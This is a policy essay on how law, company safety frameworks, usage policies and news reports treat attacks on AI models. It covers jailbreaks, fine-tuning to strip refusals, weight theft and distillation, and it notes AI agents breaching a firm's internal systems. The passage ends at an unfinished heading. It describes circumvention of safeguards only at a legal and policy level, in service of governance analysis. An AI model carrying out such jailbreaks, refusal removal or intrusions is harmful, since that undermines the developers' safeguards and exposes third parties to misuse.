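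New York probably added its harm conditions mainly to match California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how California's text replaced much of the original, and Morrison Foerster expects the alignment to make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. In her memo, Hochul called the changes "clarifications" and discussed deadlines, but the passage Davis Wright Tremaine quotes doesn't mention that a theft of weights would no longer be reportable by itself.

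### Whether to wait for harm

Harm conditions keep the number of reports down. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the end of 2025, and outside testers often find smaller vulnerabilities. If developers had to report each one, officials would receive many notices about attacks that hurt nobody and that the developer had already blocked, and they could miss the important reports. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report a developer submits, and legislative staff estimated that the office's work under the law might cost in the low millions of dollars a year.

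A condition based on harm is also clearer than one based on risk. Two honest companies could disagree about whether the same jailbreak gave "demonstrable evidence" of increased danger. Under RAISE as first passed, the more careful company would have sent more reports and might have looked less safe.

When a law requires a report only after someone is injured, officials get no early warning and have much less to learn from. SB 53's own findings describe timely reporting as a way to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". The expert group whose recommendations the bill was meant to carry out pointed to other fields, where governments also collect reports of near misses and equipment faults and can learn from them before a disaster.

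Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, a commentary on the first version of RAISE, argued that a company could meet the 72-hour deadline with two sentences giving the date, what had happened and why it was worrying. He noted that 72 hours is also a common standard for reporting cybersecurity breaches. Allowing such short reports is a good answer to the complaint that reporting distracts a company from dealing with the incident, but it does less to solve the problem of volume, because officials would still have to sort through the notices.

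The volume of reports is a much bigger concern for jailbreaks than for theft. Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, so a duty to report every theft would probably produce few reports. Early warning is also more useful after a theft, since the developer can't block the stolen copy and officials may have months to prepare before anyone misuses it. The case for waiting for an injury before requiring a report is therefore reasonable for most jailbreaks but weak for stolen weights, yet California added the injury condition to the weights clause.

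New York's new office may be able to recover some of the lost information, because the amended law lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Those might cover near misses, though a company could object that near misses go beyond the incidents the legislature chose. California's Department of Technology must review several of SB 53's definitions every year, but not the definition of "critical safety incident".

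Outsiders will have trouble judging how well the reporting rules work. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's first summary of these reports is due from 1 January 2027 and New York's from 1 January 2028. Both summaries will be anonymised and combine incidents, so readers may not be able to tell how many began with a jailbreak, a fine-tuning job or a theft.

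## Laws against people who attack or copy models

People who attack or copy models mostly face older laws that Congress aimed at hackers, disloyal employees and film pirates. These laws fit the theft of model weights well but hardly fit a jailbreak. In 2026 members of Congress proposed new penalties for distillation (training one model on another's answers), and the leading bill calls this theft.

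### What existing US law covers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a company sue people who take valuable information that it has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. An outsider who breaks into a developer's server and copies a hosted model's weights has probably violated both.

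The computer-misuse law is less useful against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his access, because he was allowed to obtain that information and his reason for doing so didn't matter under the law. An engineer who handles the weights as part of his job and copies them for a competitor could make the same defence. Trade-secret law would still apply, because he would have breached his duty to keep them secret.

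A man who jailbreaks a hosted model for help with breaking into a hospital's network has a better defence. He is allowed to send the model text, and the answer doesn't come from a file he is barred from opening. He has broken the company's terms of use, but in *Van Buren* the Court was worried about turning every such breach into a crime. It left open whether contract terms can ever set the limits of authorised access, so a prosecutor could still charge him. The case would be stronger if the company had banned him and he had come back under another name. Trade-secret law doesn't help the prosecutor much, since hacking instructions aren't the developer's secret. Breaking into the hospital's network would be a crime whether or not a model helped him.

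A customer who removes a model's refusals through a paid tuning service has permission to use that service, but the developer might sue him for breach of contract or fraud if he disguised his training file. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy on his own machine hasn't accessed anyone else's computer or taken a secret, so at most he has breached a licence.

Distillation falls between these cases. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says distillation campaigns that use thousands of fraudulent accounts likely violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Trade-secret law allows people to learn a secret through reverse engineering but not through misrepresentation. A laboratory that lies about its identity therefore takes a bigger legal risk than a customer who openly studies a model's answers. Even a strong case may achieve little if the defendant and its money are in China.

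The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the worst fit of the three laws, forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A thief who breaks the encryption on stored weights might violate it, but only if the weights are copyrightable, which is doubtful because a training process produced the numbers and no human author chose them. The law also fits jailbreaks poorly, because a trained refusal limits what the model will write for a user who already has access to the model.

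### The definition of a "model extraction attack"

In April 2026, Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its opening findings describe "model weights, model architectures, and other technical characteristics" as capabilities that foreigners acquire through "model extraction attacks". Huizenga has explained the bill in similar terms. A report by the radio station WIRX, *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*, paraphrases him as describing attacks that copy weights and architectures, then quotes him as saying, "It's called model extraction, or distillation."

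But distillation doesn't give anyone the original model's weights. The laboratory ends up with different weights, which may be arranged differently and far fewer in number.

The bill's definition is closer to what distillers do. A model extraction attack is the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

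- It gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It violates terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as a large volume of queries, coordinated use of several accounts, or a burst of activity while another model is in development. These are only signs of purpose, and the bill sets no minimum number of queries.

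Four senators introduced a companion bill in August, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. It repeats the finding about weights and nearly all of the definition, but its conditions apply to "such extraction", whereas the House bill's apply to "such querying". The House bill's definition probably excludes someone who copies a file from a server, because he hasn't queried the model. The Senate bill's definition may cover him, because he may well have extracted something and has certainly bypassed access controls.

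The table assumes that the people involved are foreign and that the model belongs to a US company, except where it says otherwise.

| Conduct | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory collects answers through fake accounts and trains its own model on them | Covered | Covered |
| A laboratory does so through an account in its own name, against the owner's terms | Covered | Covered |
| A laboratory does so through a cloud company, and only that company's terms forbid it | Covered, if the owner authorised the cloud company | Probably not covered |
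| Intruders copy the weights and never query the model | Probably not covered | Possibly covered, if they use the weights to build another model |
| A user jailbreaks the model to get help with hacking | Not covered | Not covered |
| A customer removes refusals through the developer's tuning service | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| A laboratory trains its model on answers from an open-weight model | Not covered | Not covered |
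| An American company distils a competitor's model | No penalty | No penalty |

The bill has "theft" in its title but probably doesn't cover the theft of weights. The practical harm is limited because weight theft is the attack existing law covers best. But an official who read only the title and findings would expect the bill to apply to a break-in.

The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), states the definition more loosely than the bill does. It first mentions the purpose of building another model, but then describes the sanctions as applying to any foreign entity that illicitly accesses a US-owned model. That description would cover a foreigner who jailbroke a chatbot through a stolen account, but the bill doesn't provide for sanctions in that case.

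Both bills cover more countries than their sponsors' speeches suggest. The main targets are companies based in or controlled from China or Russia, but each bill also covers any foreign person or company that conducts or attempts a model extraction attack, which could include a student in Berlin or a start-up in Toronto.

### What would happen to a distiller

Neither bill makes distillation a crime. Under H.R. 8283, officials would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out attacks or sold fraudulent accounts to attackers. The officials would publish the attackers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of government agencies would then vote on adding companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms can export to them. The President could also freeze their property in the United States and forbid Americans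 to do business with them. Criminal penalties would apply only to people who violated those sanctions.

The House bill's Entity List clause refers to entities that officials identify through routine assessments after the first one is complete. Read literally, it wouldn't require a vote on the companies in the first assessment, which would presumably include the best-known campaigns. The President could still sanction those companies. The BLADE Act closes this gap by including both the first assessment and the later ones.

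The BLADE Act also leaves the government little choice about imposing penalties. Commerce "shall" add the companies that officials identify to its list, and the President "shall" block their property, unless he certifies to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), a press release from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, says the bill would "authorize" these measures, a word that fits the House version better.

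Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends the discretion that H.R. 8283 gives the President, arguing that a President who can postpone sanctions can offer to do so if a laboratory stops its campaign. That is a good reason to prefer the House version, although the same discretion would let a President do nothing for years. The BLADE Act's waiver keeps some of this bargaining power but would require the President to justify each use in writing.

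### The memorandum, the advisory and the NIST bill

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum NSTM-4 on 23 April, the day after a House committee approved H.R. 8283. According to Just Security, the memorandum accuses foreign entities, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". It commits the government to share information with AI companies, develop good defensive practices with them and "explore" ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, criticises NSTM-4 for naming no specific penalties, but notes that it recognises legitimate distillation, including its use in making open-weight models. NSTM-4 describes the conduct more accurately than a bill about "model theft" does.

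In a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "proprietary functionalities and capabilities" through millions of requests. Some of the requests went through resellers known as transfer stations, which hide customers' locations. The agencies treat the campaigns as violations of model developers' terms of use and tell developers to look for suspicious accounts and usage patterns. They also suggest subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, which could mislead an honest customer whose traffic looked similar.

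The advisory is a warning to companies and imposes no penalties, and some of the conduct it lists wouldn't justify a penalty under H.R. 8283. The agencies include gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, among the models that Moonshot used. It isn't closed-source, so distilling it can't be a model extraction attack under the bill. The agencies also report that MiniMax used "prompt injections" to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to treat itself as a MiniMax product. MiniMax was the user and no third party had planted the text, so this isn't prompt injection as Rescorla defines it.

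Some of the dates don't fit either. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The error may be small, and it doesn't clear DeepSeek, but officials would need more accurate evidence before freezing a company's assets.

*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from October that would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The standards wouldn't punish anyone, but to write them NIST would have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-weight developers depend on. As a technical agency, NIST is probably better placed than Congress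 to make that distinction, and it can revise a standard more easily than Congress can amend a law.

### Where the bills stand

H.R. 8283 has gone furthest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 on 22 April, according to IAPS, after reassigning the State Department's tasks in the bill to the Commerce Department. In June Huizenga offered the revised text again as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), apparently to attach it to the annual defence bill, though that doesn't mean the House adopted it. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283.

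The BLADE Act is at an earlier stage. Senator Bill Hagerty introduced it on 5 August, and the U.S. Senate referred it to the banking committee the same day. Its sponsors include the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, so it has a better chance of a vote than most bills. Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides announced the NIST bill on 22 October.

### Does copying abilities do the same damage as theft?

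The sponsors of these bills think the method matters less than the result. In Johnson's CyberScoop article, Harrigan says China could stay six to twelve months behind American companies and "distill and steal" for 5 to 10% of what they spend. If the American companies ran short of money, China could use its savings to overtake them. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, Moolenaar says China is deliberately trying to steal AI models because it is behind. Hansen and Whitesides say slowing China down would also give American developers more time to make their models safe.

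Much of this is plausible. Keeping its weights secret doesn't help a developer that loses customers to a cheap imitation. Safety may suffer too, since a distilled model can have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

Distillation is less like weight theft in how much the copier gets and what the developer can do about it. Stolen weights contain everything the model can do, including abilities that its safeguards hide. A distiller gets only the answers to questions that it thinks to ask and that the model doesn't refuse, and its own model may learn from them imperfectly. The developer can also close accounts and limit further queries during a campaign, but can do nothing about a stolen copy. Just Security pointed out in the spring that the public record didn't yet show how much any particular Chinese laboratory depended on distillation. The agencies' advisory now calls distillation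 the "critical core" of these companies' development, but its summary gives far more detail about which models they queried than about how much their own models improved as a result.

Distillation is a way of training a model, so it needs chips, whereas a laboratory with stolen weights could skip the training altogether. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, wrongly contrasts distillation with training when it supports H.R. 8283 on the grounds that the bill would close a loophole through which China gets round chip export controls by distilling American models "instead of training its own". IAPS argues more carefully that advanced chips help distillers use the answers they collect. DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and IAPS thinks it probably used distillation as well. Distillation may still reduce the computing power a laboratory needs, which is a good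 reason to include it in export policy.

Calling distillation theft could also have legal consequences. IAPS points out that H.R. 8283 doesn't treat extraction as trade-secret theft, and wants Congress to add a clause deeming the attackers to have engaged in it. This would help make sanctions available under a 2022 law on stolen intellectual property. The clause would count extraction as trade-secret theft even where a court might otherwise reject that claim, for example if a laboratory used an honest account and learned only what any customer could learn from the model's answers.

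### The case for a narrower definition

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but wants Congress to change it first. She objects mainly to the condition about terms of service, because these are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid a lot of harmless conduct. Under the bill, a company could expose more foreigners to federal sanctions by changing its terms. Maldonado would limit the definition to intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities.

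Her version would still cover the fake accounts and hidden resellers in the agencies' advisory, but not a foreign laboratory that bought access honestly and then trained on millions of answers against the developer's terms. The developer knows who that customer is and can close its account, so it has less need of the government's help, though the sponsors would object that the competitive damage is the same. A compromise would keep the terms-of-service condition but apply it only to large, organised campaigns. As it stands, the bill could cover a single query made to improve another model.

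Maldonado also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence when it adds a company to the attackers list. Much of that evidence would come from American AI companies, which compete with the companies they accuse. The government couldn't reveal every classified source, but a summary would at least let the accused company point out a mistake in the dates.

She also asks for an explanation of how the government's own AI work fits the rules, because commercial models refuse up to 98% of some military queries and officials may want to use training to get around these refusals. If an agency did that by fine-tuning a licensed model, it would be removing safeguards rather than extracting capabilities, and the bill already excludes anything the owner authorises.

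### Researchers who test safeguards

Safety researchers do many of the same things as attackers. They write jailbreaks, fine-tune models to see whether they still refuse harmful requests, and collect thousands of model answers to study. Maldonado therefore wants H.R. 8283 to explicitly protect academic research, security testing and open-source development.

The bill doesn't threaten most jailbreak research, because researchers who only record a model's answers aren't building another model. They are at risk if they train something on those answers. For example, a team in London might use a hosted model's replies to train a small classifier that detects jailbreaks. If the developer's terms forbid that use, the team has technically carried out a model extraction attack. The Commerce Department would be very unlikely to pursue it, and the Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to affect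 very few additional people and entities. Under the BLADE Act, however, sanctions would follow automatically once officials had identified the team, unless the President waived them. The sponsors would give up almost nothing by exempting research, provided that a commercial laboratory couldn't qualify just by calling its work research.

In 2024, researchers sought an exemption from copyright law's ban on bypassing access controls so that they could study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The office recognised that the research was important, but concluded that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. For example, a company can close a researcher's account without relying on copyright law. The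 refusal didn't make jailbreak research illegal, but researchers still have no explicit permission to do it. The next regular review is due in 2027.

An existing exemption covers good-faith research into security flaws in software. Since 2022 the Justice Department has also told its prosecutors not to bring computer-misuse charges over good-faith security research, although companies can still sue. Treating a jailbreak as a security flaw causes trouble in rules about developers' duties, but it might help some researchers under these protections. A researcher who gets past a filter on weapons questions could more easily claim to be testing security than one who asks ordinary questions to check a model for bias.

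Under Measure 3.5 of the EU Code, signatories give independent evaluators access to their models and promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against them for their tests or for publishing the results. That should rule out both lawsuits and account closures. In return, evaluators mustn't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

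This promise is more useful to a researcher than an exemption from copyright law, because it restrains the company that controls the account. But it appears to cover only evaluators who got access from a signatory under the measure. A graduate student who finds a jailbreak while using her own subscription may not qualify, and the promise doesn't bind prosecutors or companies that haven't signed.

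The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have NIST support voluntary reporting of AI flaws. The student would then have somewhere to report her jailbreak, but she would also need to know that the developer couldn't sue her or close her account for finding it.

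## Company safety frameworks and terms of use

A student who finds a jailbreak using her own account has probably broken the developer's rules. The developer might close her account, ignore her or pay her a reward, depending largely on its terms of use and bug-bounty rules. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe what they will do as their models become more dangerous. These frameworks generally distinguish misuse from theft of the weights. Terms of use make the distinction less clearly, and some public announcements blur it further.

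### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets capability thresholds and describes the protections that each one calls for. A model crosses the first weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The developer should then argue convincingly that small groups won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". (Product surfaces are the apps and APIs through which customers use a model.)

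The policy then sets out separate defences for each route. Against misuse, the developer needs restrictions or monitoring that people can't "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Against theft, the developer needs precautions such as central control over software updates and outside applications. A newcomer can tell from this policy which defence is for which attack, but not from Measure 5.1 of the EU Code.

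The policy's wording is less clear at the higher thresholds, where the attackers are well-funded teams. It adds harm through "unauthorized access to or modification of models", which could describe an intruder who alters a model on Anthropic's servers or a thief who fine-tunes a stolen copy. For these thresholds, the policy suggests security roughly at RAND's SL4. One of them, for models that dramatically speed up AI research, also covers attackers backed by leading states, though RAND designed SL5 for those states' top priorities. Anthropic says the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers, so SL4 is only a rough guide.

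The research threshold also covers employees, who may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. An employee with such tools could misuse a model without jailbreaking it or copying anything. To address this, Anthropic suggests an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring strong enough to restrict even the chief executive.

These provisions became more pressing on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't crossed the threshold. But the SL4 language is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. Anthropic's own plan promises ambitious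 security research, central logs of AI development, and an internal team that is better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bounty program.

The separation was more formal in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which had a Deployment Standard for misuse and a Security Standard for the weights, each with its own requirements. The policy also committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. A version history from Anthropic (2026) reproduces the plans behind the two standards. It lists classifiers and jailbreak detection under "Deployment Safeguards". The "Security Safeguards" include requiring several people to approve access to the weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

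In February 2026 Anthropic replaced these standards with descriptions of the argument a developer should be able to make. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that honesty about a company's constraints is better than promises it won't keep, but raises the concern that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The new format is more flexible, but it gives outsiders fewer controls to check.

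Distinguishing jailbreaks from model theft has affected what Anthropic protects against. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard. It reasoned that the weapons threat depended on many people having models without safeguards, which was "more likely to occur through a universal jailbreak than via model theft". A universal jailbreak probably is more likely, but nobody can recall stolen weights, so theft could still deserve more protection than its likelihood suggests.

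Anthropic's treatment of distillation has also changed. Its first policy, from 2023, included protection against distillation attacks in the security standard for less capable models. The company dropped that commitment in 2024 because those models weren't yet dangerous enough. The current weapons recommendations don't mention distillation.

### The other frameworks

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's approach to severe risks. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold, and for a model that reaches "Critical" it also needs them during development. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. This framework has separate sections on "Safety mitigations" and "Security risk management", much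 like Commitments 5 and 6 of the Code.

Neither threshold requires an attack on the model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. A capability trigger is useful because protections against both jailbreaks and theft take time to build, and a theft may go unnoticed.

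Google DeepMind also relies on capability levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) distinguished security mitigations, which protect the weights from exfiltration, from deployment mitigations, which prevent misuse. The company updated the framework in April 2026 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains that the update raised security for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+". This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2, so it covers nearly the same attackers as SL3. The commentary calls the change an improvement but notes that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement.

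The phrase "security for misuse risks" could easily mislead. The security level describes how well Google DeepMind protects a model's weights from theft, and misuse is what a thief might do with them afterwards. A model could meet Security Level 2+ and still answer a cleverly worded question about weapons.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets its thresholds by how much a model would contribute to a catastrophe, whichever route the attacker takes. In the framework's 2025 predecessor, Meta said that if a model reached the critical threshold and it couldn't reduce the risk, "we will stop development" and apply a list of measures, including limits on staff access and protection against hacking or exfiltration. In the matching sentence of the 2026 version, Meta promises only to apply the listed measures. These could still amount to a stop, but the new sentence is less rigorous than the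 old one, even though Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous".

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, including xAI, the developer of Grok, and treats weight security and safeguards on deployed models as separate elements. In 2025, xAI's framework relied on refusals and input filters to prevent misuse, and the company promised enough information security to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing the model.

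| Company | Term for preventing misuse | Term for protecting the weights | What triggers stronger protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "usage of product surfaces"; "jailbreaking" | "theft of model weights" | A capability threshold |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | "Safety mitigations" | "Security risk management" | A risk tier, based on capability |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Deployment mitigations" in the 2025 version | "Security Level 2+" | A capability level |
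| Meta, April 2026 | Thresholds refer to a "threat scenario", whatever the route | "Hacking or exfiltration" in the 2025 version | A risk threshold, based on the model's contribution to a catastrophe |
| xAI, 2025 | Refusals and input filters | Information security against theft | Risk criteria that xAI set for itself |

Fine-tuning by customers is harder to classify, though it fits misuse better than theft. Anthropic's "product surfaces" could include a tuning service, but the policy's examples of defences concern jailbreaks. The policy also refers to "unauthorized" modification but, like the state laws that use a similar phrase, leaves unclear whether this covers fine-tuning by paying customers. The gap matters in practice because Amazon began offering fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in 2024.

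OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests that account for the access attackers will have, such as the ability to fine-tune a model whose weights OpenAI will release. OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss matched this approach. The framework gives less guidance on hosted models that customers can fine-tune.

### What users agree not to do

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, forbids users from bypassing the guardrails in its products without permission. Its examples include "circumvention of the account sign-up or log-in process" and telling the model to produce harmful outputs, "e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection". A person who evades an age check at sign-up therefore breaks the same rule as someone who gets weapons instructions out of the model.

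The rule also puts prompt injection next to jailbreaking, although in an injection the user is often the victim. The word "intentionally" should protect someone whose assistant obeys text hidden in an email.

The policy is more precise about other conduct.

| What someone does | Words in the policy | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords a request to get hacking instructions | "jailbreaking" | Named |
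| Returns under another name after a ban | "Circumvent a ban through the use of a different account" | Named in a separate rule |
| Uploads a disguised training file to remove refusals | "restrictions, or guardrails established within our products" | Probably covered, though no rule names fine-tuning |
| Trains another model on Claude's answers | "model distillation" | Named in a separate rule |
| Uses Claude to jailbreak another company's model | "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services" | Covered by a rule about fraud and abuse |
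| Copies the weights from a server | None about weights | Covered only if the thief uses Claude to break in |

The gap on theft is reasonable because the policy applies to people who submit inputs to Anthropic's products, and someone who steals weights may never have an account that Anthropic could close. The policy covers distillation in much more detail. A laboratory that collected answers through a hidden reseller could break separate rules on coordinated accounts, unsupported regions, resale and training on outputs. In an older version of the policy, the ban on training with outputs mentioned only "model scraping" and was in a list with spam, phishing and malware.

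Anthropic may warn users or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" their access, whichever route they used. It can warn a curious student and ban someone who distills its models, but the policy doesn't tie either penalty to a particular kind of violation.

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* also allows penalties on suspicion alone, whereas an earlier version allowed them "if we learn that you have violated" the rules. This makes it easier to act against distillers, whose purpose the company often has to infer from patterns of use. It also makes mistakes more likely, such as penalizing a chemist whose harmless questions resemble an attacker's. She has some protection because, under the current policy, a blocked request doesn't by itself indicate a violation. Customers doing legitimate security or biology work can also apply for adjusted safeguards.

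Other companies divide the conduct in similar ways. OpenAI's 2025 terms separately banned bypassing safety mitigations, using outputs to develop competing models, and trying to discover the models' underlying components. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini API had separate bans on extracting the models' parameters and using the service to develop competing models. So the phrase "bypassing safeguards" usually covers prompts and can be read to cover tuning, but the companies don't rely on it to stop people from copying outputs.

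Company announcements blur jailbreaks, fine-tuning attacks and weight theft more than safety frameworks or terms of use do. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) introduced a system that uses customer-controlled cloud storage to hold the data needed to detect misuse. Under a heading about "frontier security", it groups fraud, cyberattacks and stolen customer credentials as "attempted misuse". The grouping makes sense for a monitoring product, because unusual traffic may reveal any of them, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the product protects the model's weights.

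### Rewards for finding a way round

Bug bounties distinguish between the routes more sharply than penalties do. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company offers rewards to anyone who can identify "jailbreak techniques of concern". A user can therefore be paid for a jailbreak over which she could otherwise lose her account, provided she follows the programme's rules. The *Usage Policy* allows for this by forbidding jailbreaks only "without prior authorization".

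Anthropic may come to depend less on these outsiders. In October 2026 it reported meeting its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It tested this by comparing an automated system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

OpenAI has run separate programmes for software flaws and for jailbreaks. In 2025 it raised the top reward for exceptional security findings to $100,000, but excluded jailbreaks from that programme. Under another programme, it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biology safeguards. Google's 2025 bounty programme for AI products also excluded jailbreaks, but accepted reports of ways to steal confidential model parameters. One programme may therefore pay a researcher for a jailbreak that a different one would reject.

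### What a licence can forbid

Developers of open-weight models set their conditions in a licence, which can cover most of the same conduct. Meta's Llama 3 licence, from 2024, forbade using the model's outputs to improve other large language models. The Llama 3.1 licence allowed this but required anyone who distributed the resulting model to put "Llama" at the start of its name. The use policy for Llama 3.2 added a ban on intentionally removing safety measures. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people modify the software freely.

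A user who loses the right to run a model under such a licence can still run it. When Anthropic bans an account, its servers reject the next request. If Meta wanted to act against someone who had removed the refusals from a downloaded Llama model, it would first have to discover the change and identify who made it. It would then have to go to court, possibly in another country, and winning still wouldn't delete the copies.

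The legal claim may also be weak, because someone who got the model from a friend or a file-sharing site may never have agreed to the licence. Copyright law is an uncertain alternative, since weights may not be copyrightable.

Licences have some force against businesses that operate openly. A company that sells a modified model has a name, an address and customers who may ask about its legal rights, and a platform such as Hugging Face can remove a version that breaks the developer's terms. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network has none of these reasons to comply, and if he runs the model on his own computer, the developer will probably never know.

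## How news reports describe the routes

Few people read a developer's terms of use or safety framework, so the public probably learns about attacks on AI models mostly from the news. A reporter may write "hack" when someone tricks a chatbot, when someone breaks into the company that makes it, or when a model breaks into another company on its own. The word is often accurate, but readers can't tell from it whether the model was the target, the tool or the intruder.

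The table below compares twelve news reports from 2025 and 2026. They cover the three routes, distillation, and models that acted without being asked, and the selection favors events that the companies involved have described themselves. Because the reports were picked to cover this range, they can illustrate the problem but not show how common it is, which would require a systematic sample.

### Break-ins at AI companies

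In October 2026 a cybersecurity startup called Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Yildirim (2026) explains in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that the agents exploited flaws in business software made by other companies. Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach salaries, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached some sales, human resources and IT systems, but said the startup had not accessed model weights, source code or users' conversations.

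Anthropic also said that Cathedral had earlier tried for several days to breach Anthropic's own software and failed. The work was part of a programme that rewards researchers for finding security flaws, but Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

"Hacked Anthropic" is a fair description of this breach, but someone who saw only the headline might think that Claude itself was compromised. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) avoids most of that risk by naming the systems. Yildirim's article also makes clear that the weights were safe, but it later describes officials' fears that Chinese hackers could use Anthropic's trade secrets to replicate its models. Those fears are reasonable, and internal messages can contain secrets, but intruders without the weights or source code would still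 be far from having a copy of Claude.

Greig's headline about the October break-ins at Fireworks AI has the opposite problem. It mentions stolen data and billing information, but 林 reports that the intruders also reached incomplete model weights belonging to customers. A customer who saw only the headline might check its invoices and change its passwords. Exposed weights would be more serious, because the customer can't replace them as easily as a password.

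In another case, outsiders used information from a breach at the recruitment company Mercor to help them gain access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. Tom's Hardware correctly described this as unauthorised access, because the group was using the model without permission and Anthropic could cut them off once it identified them. If the headline had called Mythos stolen, readers might have thought Anthropic could no longer stop the group from using it.

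### Tricking a hosted model

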